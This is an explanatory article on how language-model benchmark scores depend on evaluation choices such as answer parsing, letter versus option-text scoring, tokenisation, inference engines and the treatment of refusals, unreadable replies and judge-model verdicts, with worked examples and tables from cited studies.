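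Hochlehnert and colleagues compared trained and untrained models under the same conditions and confirmed some of the reported gains but not others. Three reinforcement learning methods raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4%, though the version that Qwen's own developers had trained to follow instructions was already available and scored 82.9%. The developers of Open-RS had reported improvements of 10 to 15% over a small DeepSeek model on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement.

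### Why random rewards helped Qwen

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), one of the seven papers that Chandak and colleagues criticised, reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Random rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models.

If the untrained model had lost marks only because of its format, a reward for format should have recovered most of them. In the first version of their paper, Shao and colleagues report that such a reward added 13.8 points, less than the random reward did. Answers the grader failed to read could still explain part of the gain, but this result makes it less likely that they explain all of it.

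Shao and colleagues point instead to GRPO, the training algorithm. GRPO limits, or clips, how far each update can change the model, and they argue that this clipping strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, even when the rewards carry no information. One such tendency in Qwen was reasoning in code, which rose from 65% of replies to more than 90%. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a much simpler problem, a choice between two options with the same average reward. GRPO drifted towards the option the model initially preferred, while a standard algorithm did not.

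According to Gupta and Joshi, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains, and reports gains for models outside the Qwen family. Another possible explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a newer benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

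In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the Spurious Rewards team replied to the criticism about baselines that its results held across several prompts. It also found that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4% compared with Qwen's default prompt. This also supports the critics' point, because it shows that changing the prompt could raise the untrained model's score by nearly as much as random rewards had.

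Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend a checker that tests whether expressions are equivalent, because it makes false gains from formatting less likely. They also ask researchers to publish the models' outputs. Anyone can then score the replies from before and after training with the same checker and compare their parse rates. If the parse rate rose from 60% to 99%, for example, much of the improvement in score may come from formatting.

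## Multiple-choice tests: reading the letter or reading the probabilities

On a multiple-choice test, the correct answer is a single letter, so the harness doesn't have to check whether two formulas are equal. An evaluator can also take the answer from the probabilities the model assigns to the options, without using a written reply. There are several ways to do this, and they can give the same model very different scores on the same questions.

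### One question scored four ways

An example question is "What mainly causes the tides?", with the options A. Wind, B. The Moon's gravity, C. Earthquakes and D. Melting ice. The probabilities in this example are hypothetical.

One method is to show the model the question and options, then extract the letter from its reply, such as B from "The answer is B".

To compare letters instead, the harness ends the same prompt with "Answer:" and reads the probability that each letter comes next. If these are 10% for A, 30% for B, 3% for C and 2% for D, the harness records B. It does so even if the most probable next token is "The", at 40%, because it compares only the four letters. If the model had written a reply, the reply would have begun with "The", and an extractor that accepted only a bare letter would have found no answer.

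The harness can also compare the full texts of the options, which researchers call cloze scoring. The prompt usually contains only the question. The harness appends each option in turn and calculates how probable the model finds it. For an option k with tokens t₁ to tₙ after a prompt x, the score is a sum of logarithms:

S(k) = Σⱼ log P(tⱼ | x, t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁)

Each extra token lowers this sum, so it favours short options. Length normalisation corrects for this by dividing S(k) by the number of tokens or characters. The choice can change the answer:

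| Option | Probability of each token | Sum of logs | Mean per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.02 | −3.91 | −3.91 |
| The Moon's gravity | 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 | −4.93 | −1.23 |
| Earthquakes | 0.005 | −5.30 | −5.30 |
| Melting ice | 0.001, 0.5 | −7.60 | −3.80 |

"Wind" has the highest sum, and "The Moon's gravity" has the highest mean. The mean can instead favor a long option if its later words follow predictably from its earlier ones. Another variant subtracts the option's log probability without the question, so that an option doesn't score higher just because it is a common phrase.

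An evaluator who has stored the sums and lengths can switch between sum and mean without rerunning the model, but switching from letters to option texts requires a new run.

### Three versions of MMLU in 2023

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models had much lower MMLU scores there than in the LLaMA paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the evaluation code. Meta had adapted the original code from MMLU's developers at Berkeley, while the leaderboard used EleutherAI's harness. Hugging Face ran both versions and a third, from Stanford's HELM, on the same models.

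The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters. HELM had the model generate its answer and checked whether it was the right letter, so a model that wrote some other word scored nothing. EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of whole answers, each consisting of a letter and the text of its option. The scores (in %) were:

| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
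|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama 7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Falcon 40B came third under the original code and HELM but first under the harness. Falcon 7B rose from last place under the original code to fifth under the harness. The harness also narrowed the spread of scores. Strong models lost up to 14.8 points compared with the original code, while weak models that had scored close to chance gained up to 9.6.

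Scores from generating a letter and from comparing letter probabilities never differed by more than 2.4 points. All three versions put five worked examples in the prompt, which teaches a model to answer with a letter. The harness left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices:", so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the scoring rule. But the original code and HELM also worded their prompts slightly differently from each other, with little effect, which suggests that most of the gap came from scoring whole answers.

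Hugging Face pointed out that someone who had reproduced LLaMA 65B perfectly would have got 48.8% from the harness, compared it with the published figure and concluded that the training had failed. Contributors then changed the harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face rescored the leaderboard.

### Letters or option texts

Neither letters nor option texts give higher scores on every test. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, tested 22 models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families on eight benchmarks, without worked examples. They divided each option's log probability by its number of tokens. The average scores on six of the benchmarks (in %) were:

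| Test | Letters | Option texts |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science) | 89.1 | 62.6 |
| MMLU | 63.6 | 40.1 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 69.4 | 39.7 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a description continues) | 34.4 | 70.8 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 60.3 | 78.0 |
| WinoGrande (filling a gap in a sentence) | 58.1 | 65.6 |

Many questions in the first three tests, such as those that begin "Which of the following" or include "None of the above", make sense only when the prompt lists all the options. In HellaSwag, the task is to choose the most likely continuation of a text, which is close to what models learn to predict in training. Giving the model up to ten worked examples narrowed the gaps but often did not close them.

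On ARC-Easy, Biderman and colleagues found that GPT-NeoX-20B scored far higher with option texts than with letters, but newer models score higher with letters. The best method for a test therefore depends partly on the models, and a method chosen for models from 2022 may underestimate models from 2026.

Part of each gap in the table comes from the prompt, because the model saw the options only when it was choosing a letter. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the prompt from the effect of scoring letters in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*. They tested 18 open models on 2,399 questions, scoring them in three ways: option texts without letters in the prompt, option texts with letters in the prompt, and letters alone with that same prompt. When the prompt was the same, scoring letters instead of option texts made a model's success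 depend more on which option was correct. When they reassigned the letters but kept the options' wording and order, the models chose the same option only 57% of the time.

These effects barely changed the order of the models. Rankings from letters and from unlabelled option texts correlated at 0.98, based on fitted scores that account for each question's difficulty. The models ranged from 360 million to 32 billion parameters, so most of the differences between them were probably too large for the scoring method to reverse.

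Very small models can fail to use the letters at all. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. One of their tests, HaluEval, offers two answers and always lists the correct one first. When scored by letter, SmolLM2-135M got 97.5% in that order and 0.5% when they reversed it, because it chose the first option almost every time. It got 47.6% when it scored the text of each option separately instead.

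Abbas and colleagues wanted to know how quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, affects accuracy. For the largest SmolLM2 model on HaluEval, the answer depended on the scoring rule:

| Scoring rule | Change in accuracy after 4-bit quantisation (points) |
|---|---|
| Option texts, mean per token | +9.8 |
| Option texts, sum | +0.8 |
| Letters, original order | −13.6 |
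| Letters, average of both orders | −7.3 |

All but the second change were statistically significant, so a researcher could have reported that quantisation helped the model, hurt it or made no difference. Quantisation changed which position the model preferred, but that doesn't fully explain the results, because scoring by letter still showed a loss after averaging over both orders. Across all the models and tests, the changes measured with letters and those measured with option texts had a correlation of only 0.10, whereas noise alone would have lowered it only to about 0.77. Larger models may be less affected, because many of these small ones score near chance.

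### Letter probabilities at the wrong position

Comparing the probabilities of the answer letters works only if the model would give its letter at the position the harness reads. It may not do so with a chat template, which wraps the prompt in special markers that show the model where the user's message ends and its reply begins. After the last marker, the model may start with an introduction or reasoning instead of a letter.

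Verma tested one model, recorded as Qwen3-14B, on the same 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways. With a chat template and a generated reply, the model scored 77.20% without worked examples and 75.20% with five. With a plain prompt and five examples, it scored 75.80% when its answers were taken from the probabilities of the choices. When the harness used the chat template but read the letter probabilities at the first position of the reply, the score fell to 21.10%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

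The three compatible methods gave scores within 2 points of each other, or 20 questions. That is close enough for a rough estimate of the model's ability, but the difference could still change the order of two close competitors. The fourth method's score doesn't measure the model's knowledge.

Verma then compared generated replies with letter probabilities after a chat template on two other models, in a replication planned for 500 questions. The gap was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 points for Mistral-7B, compared with about 56 for the Qwen model. An evaluator therefore can't correct for reading the wrong position by adding a fixed number of points, and a trial on Mistral would not have revealed the problem. Verma did not establish why the gaps differ, but suggested the templates, the tokenisation of the letters and the models' later training as possible causes.

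*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* reports that reading probabilities can produce a higher or lower score than reading generated answers. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scored 86.6% with probabilities and 45.7% when a regular expression extracted its generated answers. Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% with probabilities and 85.9% with generated answers. The median gap among the eight affected models was only 2.8 points, so testing most of them would not have revealed the large errors in these two.

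A simple check can catch many of these failures. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the permitted answers before rescaling them to 100%. In the tides example, this total is 45%. If the total is close to zero, the harness is ranking four tokens that the model would almost never have produced, and it may be reading the wrong position. Even when the total is high, the model might choose a different answer after reasoning.

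### One space before the letter

Even at the right position, the harness can read the probability of the wrong token. Most tokenisers have separate tokens for a letter with and without a space before it. In Llama 3.1, "D" is token 35 and " D" is token 423. If the prompt ends with "Answer:", the harness should read the probability of " D". If the prompt ends with "Answer:" and a space, it should read the probability of "D". The two prompts look the same to a reader, but the model receives different tokens and gives different probabilities.

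Researchers differ on whether to include a space before the answer letter, and even a single evaluation library may treat the space differently from one dataset to another. The letters in the list of options normally have no space before them, so "D" matches the token already in the prompt. But a tokeniser produces " D" when it processes the complete text "Answer: D", so the model was trained on that form.

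Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared the two on MMLU with 15 models. Every model scored higher when the space was part of the letter's token. The gains ranged from 0.11 to 2.46 points, and 13 of the 15 were statistically significant. They were large enough to change the top model:

| Model | Space in the prompt, "D" scored | Space in the token, " D" scored |
|---|---|---|
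| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31 | 82.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93 | 83.24 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 72.82 | 74.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47 | 63.93 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.17 | 60.28 |

The largest reported gap is 11.7 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B on HellaSwag, so large models can be affected too. For Llama 3.1 8B, the space mattered more than the order of the options. The space made no difference when digits replaced the letters, because the tokeniser always splits a space from a digit. When the model reasoned before answering, the gain shrank to 0.47 points and was no longer significant.

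Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend keeping the space in the same token as the answer letter. For most models, this also made the probabilities better calibrated, so answers given 70% probability were right closer to 70% of the time. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average calibration error fell from 2.58 to 0.50 points. The tests covered only open models, because the method needs access to the probabilities, and the largest had 72 billion parameters.

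Another approach is to count both tokens. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* adds the probabilities of each answer with and without the space. This avoids choosing between the two forms, but it can select an answer that the model would not have written. If one answer has two forms with 25% each and another has a single form with 40%, adding them selects the first, at 50%, although a model that always writes its most probable token would give the second.

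### Separating the parser from the prompt and the engine

The LLaMA 65B discrepancy is still a standard example of why scores from different harnesses are hard to compare. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) cites it when introducing a public database of results for more than 22,000 models. The database keeps both the 63.7% and the 48.8% as valid records, each stored with the details of its evaluation.

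Differences between harnesses are often much smaller. *dQwen3.5* (2026) remeasured 18 published scores for other models in its own harness, and the median difference was about 2 points. On MMLU, two of the three models came within 0.2 points of their published scores. Scores on two programming tests were about 13 points off. The paper attributes these gaps to different choices in generating or post-processing the replies, so parsing may be only part of the cause.

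Switching harnesses usually changes more than answer extraction. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* ran eight cybersecurity benchmarks through one standard harness, and nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. On a 100-question selection from MMLU, the old and new rankings had a correlation of −0.47. But the new harness also changed prompts, token limits and decoding, so these shifts do not isolate the effect of parsing.

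Changing the prompt alone can move a score as much as a bad parser can. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five worked examples in five different orders before the same 1,000 MMLU questions, and its accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%.

Another possible cause is the inference engine, the software that loads a model's weights and computes its tokens. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five models on five engines and a reference implementation, with the same weights, prompts, hardware and decoding settings. The largest difference was 16.6 points, for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that scored 78.47% on GSM8K with the reference implementation and 61.87% with the Ollama engine.

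Most of that gap came from Ollama's defaults. Ollama added a start-of-text token to the prompt, and removing it raised the score by 7.35 points. Ollama also penalized tokens that had already appeared, a poor setting for calculations that repeat numbers. Switching off the penalty raised the score by 11.67 points in a separate test. These defaults changed the replies themselves, so a better parser could not have recovered the points.

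Even without such defaults, engines differ slightly because they round and add numbers in different ways. For the three Qwen3 models, all the engines gave GSM8K scores within 0.4 points of each other. Pape and colleagues found that the order of the five models matched the reference in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark. In the other, two models with similar scores switched places on a science test of 198 questions.

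Probability scoring involves no generated text, but its results also depend on how the engine computes. Abbas and colleagues found that with one common 8-bit format, models chose different answers depending on which questions the engine processed together. Regrouping the questions changed 0.8–6.4% of the models' choices, compared with at most 0.6% at 16 bits.

Ordinary bugs in harnesses add to these differences. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, classified 16,560 user-reported problems in 57 harnesses, and 8.3% were scoring errors. Missing features, poor documentation and missing input checks were each more common. The true share may be higher, because a scoring error may shift a number only slightly, which is harder to notice than a crash.

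If two harnesses disagree about a model's generated answers, an evaluator can run both extractors on both sets of saved replies. Differences between the extractors on the same replies come from parsing, while differences between the two sets under one extractor come from the prompt, the decoding settings or the engine. For probability scoring, the evaluator can save the exact prompt tokens and the log probability of every candidate answer. If the tokens differ, the harnesses gave the model different inputs. If the prompts and candidates match but the log probabilities differ, the cause is the engine or the weights it loaded. If the log probabilities match too, the harnesses must be using different rules to choose among the candidates.

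## Counting refusals and unreadable replies

Even a well-tested extractor finds no answer in some replies. Evaluators must decide how those replies affect the score, and that decision alone can change which of two models ranks higher.

### Why an answer can be missing

| Cause | What the harness receives | What might recover an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A statement that the model cannot or will not answer | A prompt that allows guessing |
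| Format error | An answer in a form the extractor can't read | A better extractor, on the same reply |
| Truncation | Text that stops before the answer | A new reply with a higher cap |
| Server error | An error message or nothing | The same request again |
| Contradictory answers | Two or more answers and no clear choice | Often nothing, because the reply has no single answer |

Many evaluations put refusals, failed requests, and cut-off or empty replies into one category called "invalid". *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) counts them separately. Of 82,935 calls to GPT-5, 195 ended in a refusal, 74 failed, 9 hit the output limit and 1 returned an empty reply. The researchers did not use numbers on the rating scale that appeared in refusals, because the model had declined to rate the society in question and offered a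 general estimate instead. An extractor that takes the last number would have recorded that estimate as an answer.

Counting refusals and unreadable replies separately also shows what needs fixing. In *JudgeSense* (2026), merging one judge model's refusals with its malformed verdicts would have raised its apparent format-failure rate from 22.4% to 41.7%.

### Five policies and their formulas

Suppose a harness asks N questions, reads an answer in V of the replies and finds that C of those answers are correct. On a multiple-choice test with k options, an evaluator can choose among these policies:

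| Policy | Score |
|---|---|
| Count missing answers as wrong (strict accuracy) | C/N |
| Drop them (conditional accuracy) | C/V |
| Credit a random guess | (C + (N − V)/k)/N |
| Ask again | Update V and C, then apply another policy to whatever is still missing |
| Report them separately | Any of these scores, with the number of missing answers by cause |

The three formulas differ only in what they assume about the missing answers. Let g be the share of them that would have been correct if the model had given a readable answer every time. The model's accuracy on all N questions would then be

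(C + g · (N − V))/N

Strict accuracy sets g to 0, and the random-guess policy sets it to 1/k. Dropping the missing answers sets g to C/V, which assumes that the model would have done as well on those questions as on the rest. The true g is between 0 and 1, so the accuracy is between C/N and (C + N − V)/N. The gap between these bounds is the share of unreadable replies. The bounds hold whatever the reason answers are missing, provided the extractor read the other replies correctly.

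Suppose two models are each asked 1,000 four-option questions. Model X gives 1,000 readable replies, 700 of them correct. Model Y gives 900 readable replies, 660 of them correct.

| Policy | Model X | Model Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count missing answers as wrong | 70.0% | 66.0% | X |
| Credit a random guess | 70.0% | 68.5% | X |
| Drop missing answers | 70.0% | 73.3% | Y |
| Bounds | 70.0% | 66.0% to 76.0% | undecided |

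Model Y would tie if 40 of its 100 missing answers were correct. If Y mostly ran out of tokens on hard questions, it would probably have got fewer than 40 right. More than 40 may be correct if Y wrote clear answers that the extractor couldn't read. A person could check the second possibility by reading the 100 replies.

Published evaluations use all of these policies. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), which tests whether models can answer multiple-choice questions without seeing the question, scores an invalid output as 0.25 because its unusual prompts might confuse a model. It also reports results with invalid outputs counted as wrong. In 100 of its 108 combinations of prompt, model and dataset, more than 95% of outputs were valid, so counting invalid outputs as wrong would lower those scores by less than 1.25 points.

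Papers differ in how they treat replies with several answers. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) marks a reply that names several letters as wrong. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) drops unreadable replies, 47% of which were contradictory answers, on the ground that they are faults in the model rather than the parser. That seems a better reason to count them as wrong, since a user would have received no usable answer either. Only 1.3% of replies were unreadable, so dropping them had little effect on the scores.

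Retrying makes sense after a server error, but retrying after refusals and format errors gives extra attempts to the models that fail most often. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) scores the first valid reply to each of 1,273 questions, then repeats the analysis counting every failed first call as wrong. The comparison shows how much the retries contributed.

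An evaluator also needs a rule for replies that stay unreadable after the last retry. *Likert or Not* (2025), in which models score documents for relevance, allows up to three retries and then assigns a score of zero. This treats a failed call as if the model had found the document irrelevant.

### Missing answers are rarely a random sample

Dropping missing answers can distort a model's score because models fail to give a readable answer more often on hard questions. In the tests by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter Ministral-3 model broke the answer format on 0.0% of ARC-Easy questions and 25.0% of GPQA questions. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, Yang and Hou (2026) found the same pattern with truncation. With a cap of 2,048 tokens, 49 of 450 Qwen replies to MATH problems ended without a final answer, compared with 5 of 300 DeepSeek replies. None of the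 750 replies to an easier science test did.

In *Auditing the Judge* (2026), dropping the 8.6% of solutions that Llama 3.1 8B failed to finish lowered its error rate on one set of MATH problems from 37.1% to 31.2%.

Refusals can depend on difficulty too. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) represents this by giving each question two hidden scores with correlation ρ, one for the model's tendency to refuse and one for its tendency to be wrong. The model refuses if the first score passes a threshold, and would answer wrongly if the second passes a separate threshold.

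Suppose a model would get 70% of questions right if it answered them all, but it refuses 20%. If ρ is 0, the refusals are unrelated to difficulty. Conditional accuracy stays at 70%, but strict accuracy falls to 56%, which understates the model's ability. If ρ is close to 1, the model refuses only questions that it would have got wrong. Strict accuracy stays at 70%, but conditional accuracy rises to 87.5%, which overstates the model's ability.

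The rate of missing answers can also depend on the experimental condition. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) varied identity cues, such as names, in requests for housing recommendations. For one GPT-5.6 model, 4.74% of replies were unreadable when the request had no cue and 2.37% when it included one of the names, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tested whether models could detect disturbances to their internal computation. The disturbances themselves made replies harder to parse, so dropping unreadable replies removed more trials from the disturbed group, which mattered most to the experiment.

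One way to handle unreadable replies is to calculate the worst case. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect a model's yes-or-no judgments, could not parse 7.09% of 84,088 replies. The rate was 28.4% for Qwen3 30B and 0.05% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. *AMEL* fills in every missing judgment first with the answer that would most strengthen the main effect, then with the answer that would most weaken it. Both extremes are implausible because all the missing replies would have to shift the effect in the same direction, but an effect that holds in both cases does not depend on how the researcher treats those replies.

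### Unreadable replies under two answer formats

Chen and Li (2026), in *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?*, had two 8-billion-parameter models decide whether evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was insufficient. In one format the model had to reply with a code, A, B or C. In the other it had to write the exact label, such as "SUPPORTS". The parser rejected anything else. Qwen3-8B almost never failed, but the share of unreadable replies from Llama-3.1-8B (in %) depended on both the format and the dataset:

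| Dataset | Codes | Labels | Codes, lenient parser | Labels, lenient parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 4.3 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| FEVEROUS | 9.3 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 1.7 |
| SciFact | 0.6 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The lenient parser accepted small variations in case and punctuation, and answers followed by an explanation, if only one reading was possible. It recovered most of the replies with labels but fewer of those with codes on the first two datasets. This reversed the comparison on FEVER, where codes caused fewer failures under the exact rule but labels caused fewer under the lenient one.

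These failures are hard to assign to a single cause. On each dataset, more than 92% of Llama's unreadable replies reached the 16-token cap. But many of those had already broken the exact-answer rule by starting an explanation, so a higher cap alone would not have made them valid.

The choice of parser hardly affected the study's main estimates of how much a score rises when the evidence is better. Switching to the lenient parser changed them by at most 0.17 points.

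Chen and Li also show that an unreadable reply does not always lower a score as much as a wrong one. SciFact's score is 2C/(P + R), where C is the number of abstracts the model judges correctly with the right supporting sentences, P is the number it judges to support or contradict a claim, and R is the number that are relevant. An unreadable reply adds nothing to P, but a wrong verdict of "supports" increases P and so lowers the score.

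### Apparent gains in the CAVEWOMAN audit

Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026), in *CAVEWOMAN*, tested whether terse language makes models cheaper to run. In one part of the study, eight models answered the same questions twice, once with reasoning in full sentences and once in a telegraphic style without articles, conjunctions or prepositions. Both prompts asked for a last line of the form "Answer: X", and unreadable replies counted as wrong. On the science and mathematics questions in MMLU, some models seemed to do much better when they wrote less:

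| Model | Full sentences (%) | Telegraphic (%) | Change in score (points) | Change in parse rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 36.5 | 71.9 | +35.3 | +38.7 |
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 85.1 | +13.9 | +16.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.9 | 66.6 | +3.7 | +14.1 |

For all three models, the parse rate rose by more than the score. The extractor could read only 49.2% of Gemma's replies in full sentences, but about 87.9% of its telegraphic ones. Gemma's conditional accuracy rose from about 74% to 82%, much less than its strict accuracy did. The bounds on its accuracy are 36.5% to 87.3% for full sentences and 71.9% to 84.0% for the telegraphic style, so the true change could be anything from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 48. Relative to their starting values, Qwen's score rose by about 6% and its parse rate by at least 14%, so its conditional accuracy must have fallen.

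The full-sentence replies had a cap of 400 tokens, and some may have reached it before giving an answer. Being cut off would be a drawback of long replies under a tight cap, but it would not show that terse writing improves reasoning.

Adeyemi and colleagues therefore report a gain over the uncompressed version only if the extractor could read at least 95% of that version's replies. Of the 80 combinations of model, dataset and condition, 45 fell below that threshold. The most extreme case was Claude Sonnet 4.6 on CommonsenseQA with a neutral prompt that requested no answer format, where the parse rate was 3.7% and the score was 1.0%. The same model scored 88.2% with the prompt that asked for an "Answer:" line. Removing words from the question under the neutral prompt appeared to raise the score from 1.0% to 6.0%, although it is hard to see how a less complete question could help.

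The 95% rule catches large errors but can miss small ones. GPT-4o's gain of 4.1 points on GSM8K passes the test, but a parse rate of 95% leaves up to 5 points unaccounted for, which is more than the gain. A stricter rule would compare the gain with the share of missing replies.

### Whether a refusal is a wrong answer

In *JMed48k*, Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on questions from Japanese licensing examinations for doctors, nurses and nine other health professions. They counted refusals, parse failures, server errors and missing outputs as wrong. This gives every model the same denominator and stops a model from raising its score by declining hard questions. They also argue that a licensing examination measures correct answers rather than the ability to choose which questions to answer.

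The argument about declining hard questions is strong, because under conditional accuracy a model that answered one easy question correctly and refused the other 999 would score 100%. But strict accuracy encourages a model to guess rather than admit it doesn't know, since only a guess can earn a point. On questions about opinions or hazardous knowledge, the evaluator may even want to measure refusals. The case for giving a zero is weakest for server errors, because they may reflect the provider's capacity or the harness's settings, such as the token cap that made GPT-5.4 fail on SecEval.

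A second experiment by Xun and colleagues shows how much the treatment of refusals can matter. They asked 2,579 questions with their images and again without them, and took the fall in accuracy as a measure of how much a model uses the images. Without the images, GPT-5 refused 11.2% of the questions and GPT-5 mini 20.3%, typically explaining that the figure was missing. That is a sensible reply, but strict scoring counts it as an error and so makes the images look more useful. The measured benefit of the images (in points) was:

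| Treatment of refusals | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 22.9 | 23.1 |
| Drop the question | 17.0 | 12.2 |
| Credit at the rate measured by forced guessing | 20.1 | 18.1 |

GPT-5 mini seems to benefit slightly more when refusals count as wrong, and GPT-5 benefits more under the other two treatments.

For the last row, Xun and colleagues measured g directly by sending 746 refused questions back with an instruction to guess if necessary. GPT-5 got 25.0% right and GPT-5 mini 24.5%, not far above the roughly 20% expected from random choice. They conclude that the refusals were due to missing knowledge rather than excessive caution. When the two models answered without an image, they were right about 64% and 62% of the time. The refused questions were clearly harder for them, so treating those questions like the rest would be a mistake here. The last row is the best estimate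 of the three, though it requires another call for every refusal.

### Publishing both scores

When the cause of the missing answers is unclear, an evaluator can publish both strict and conditional accuracy. Bradley (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Evaluations*, does this for a reading test in which random characters replace part of the text. The main method divides correct answers by valid answers. An appendix divides them by questions asked and plots each model's rate of invalid answers. Most invalid answers came from broken JSON, and only a small share came from safety refusals.

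Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, publish both scores for models that predict how real people answered two surveys, the US General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. One prompt asked for a single answer, and another asked for a probability for each option, in JSON. The second prompt produced many unreadable replies from two of the four models:

| Model and survey | Unreadable (%) | Accuracy on readable replies (%) | Accuracy with unreadable replies counted as wrong (%) |
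|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, General Social Survey | 57 | 51 | 22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, World Values Survey | 85 | 18 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, World Values Survey | 40 | 27 | 16 |

Chen and colleagues prefer the stricter figure when a synthetic respondent has to return a usable answer. The two figures are the same for the other models. Their main conclusion is that none of the models predicts individuals' answers better than a simple lookup of how people with the same demographics usually answer. This holds under both scores, because the lookup always gives an answer and counting unreadable replies as wrong can only lower the models' scores. The 100-token cap may have caused some of the failures, since it left little room for a ten-option answer in JSON.

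The lookup also gives a rough check on whether the missing answers came from harder cases. It was right for 38.8% of all World Values Survey respondents and 40.4% of those for whom Haiku gave a readable answer, so the people with missing answers were slightly harder to predict. An evaluator could make the same check on any benchmark by scoring a model with few missing answers on the questions where another model's answers are missing.

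Publishing both scores can also show that the choice is unimportant. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) asked models to sort 38,377 documents into sixteen categories. The parser failed on 9 documents for gpt-oss-20b and 2,771 for Mistral 7B. Dropping documents with unreadable replies raised Mistral's accuracy by about three points on each of three prompts. No comparison between prompts changed direction or gained or lost statistical significance. The largest reported change in the gap between two prompts for Mistral was from 2.4 to 2.9 points.

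## Reading the verdict of a judge model

Many tasks, such as drafting a letter or explaining a bug, have no single correct answer. Evaluators often give such tasks to two models and have a judge model pick the better reply. The judge's verdict is also generated text, so software has to extract it. Like a tested model, the judge can run out of tokens, refuse or break the required format.

### From a written comparison to a win rate

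Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark scored by a judge model, has 500 difficult user prompts. For each prompt, the judge receives one reply from the candidate model and one from a fixed baseline model, labelled A and B. In the simplest verdict format, a judge compares the replies in writing and ends with the tag `[[A]]`, `[[B]]`, or `[[C]]` for a tie. The double brackets help the extractor find the verdict because a written comparison mentions A and B many times, but seldom in that form.

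The extractor finds the tag, and the harness looks up which model had that label. The candidate gets 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and its win rate is the average over all prompts. A misread verdict can distort the result more than a misread answer on an ordinary test, because it can credit one model's win to the other.

Judges may also favour whichever reply comes first, so evaluators often have them judge each pair in both orders and average the results. The software has to swap the labels back in the second verdict before averaging. Otherwise, every consistent preference would average out to a tie.

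Arena-Hard uses five labels, from `[[A>>B]]` (A is significantly better) to `[[B>>A]]`. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) ran a judge on the benchmark's newer version under eight sets of instructions. The parser took the last label in double brackets or, if there was none, the last in single brackets, so the judge could discuss the labels before choosing one. An evaluator must also decide how much weight to give a strong preference. Arena-Hard counts it as three wins, while Yorke spaced the five labels equally. Both methods led to the same conclusions in Yorke's study.

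### One hundred comparisons with 24 unreadable verdicts

Suppose a judge model compares a candidate with a baseline on 100 prompts. The extractor finds 45 wins for the candidate, 31 losses and no ties, and can't parse the other 24 verdicts.

| Treatment of the 24 unreadable verdicts | Calculation | Candidate's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 45/76 | 59.2% |
| Count them as ties | (45 + 12)/100 | 57.0% |
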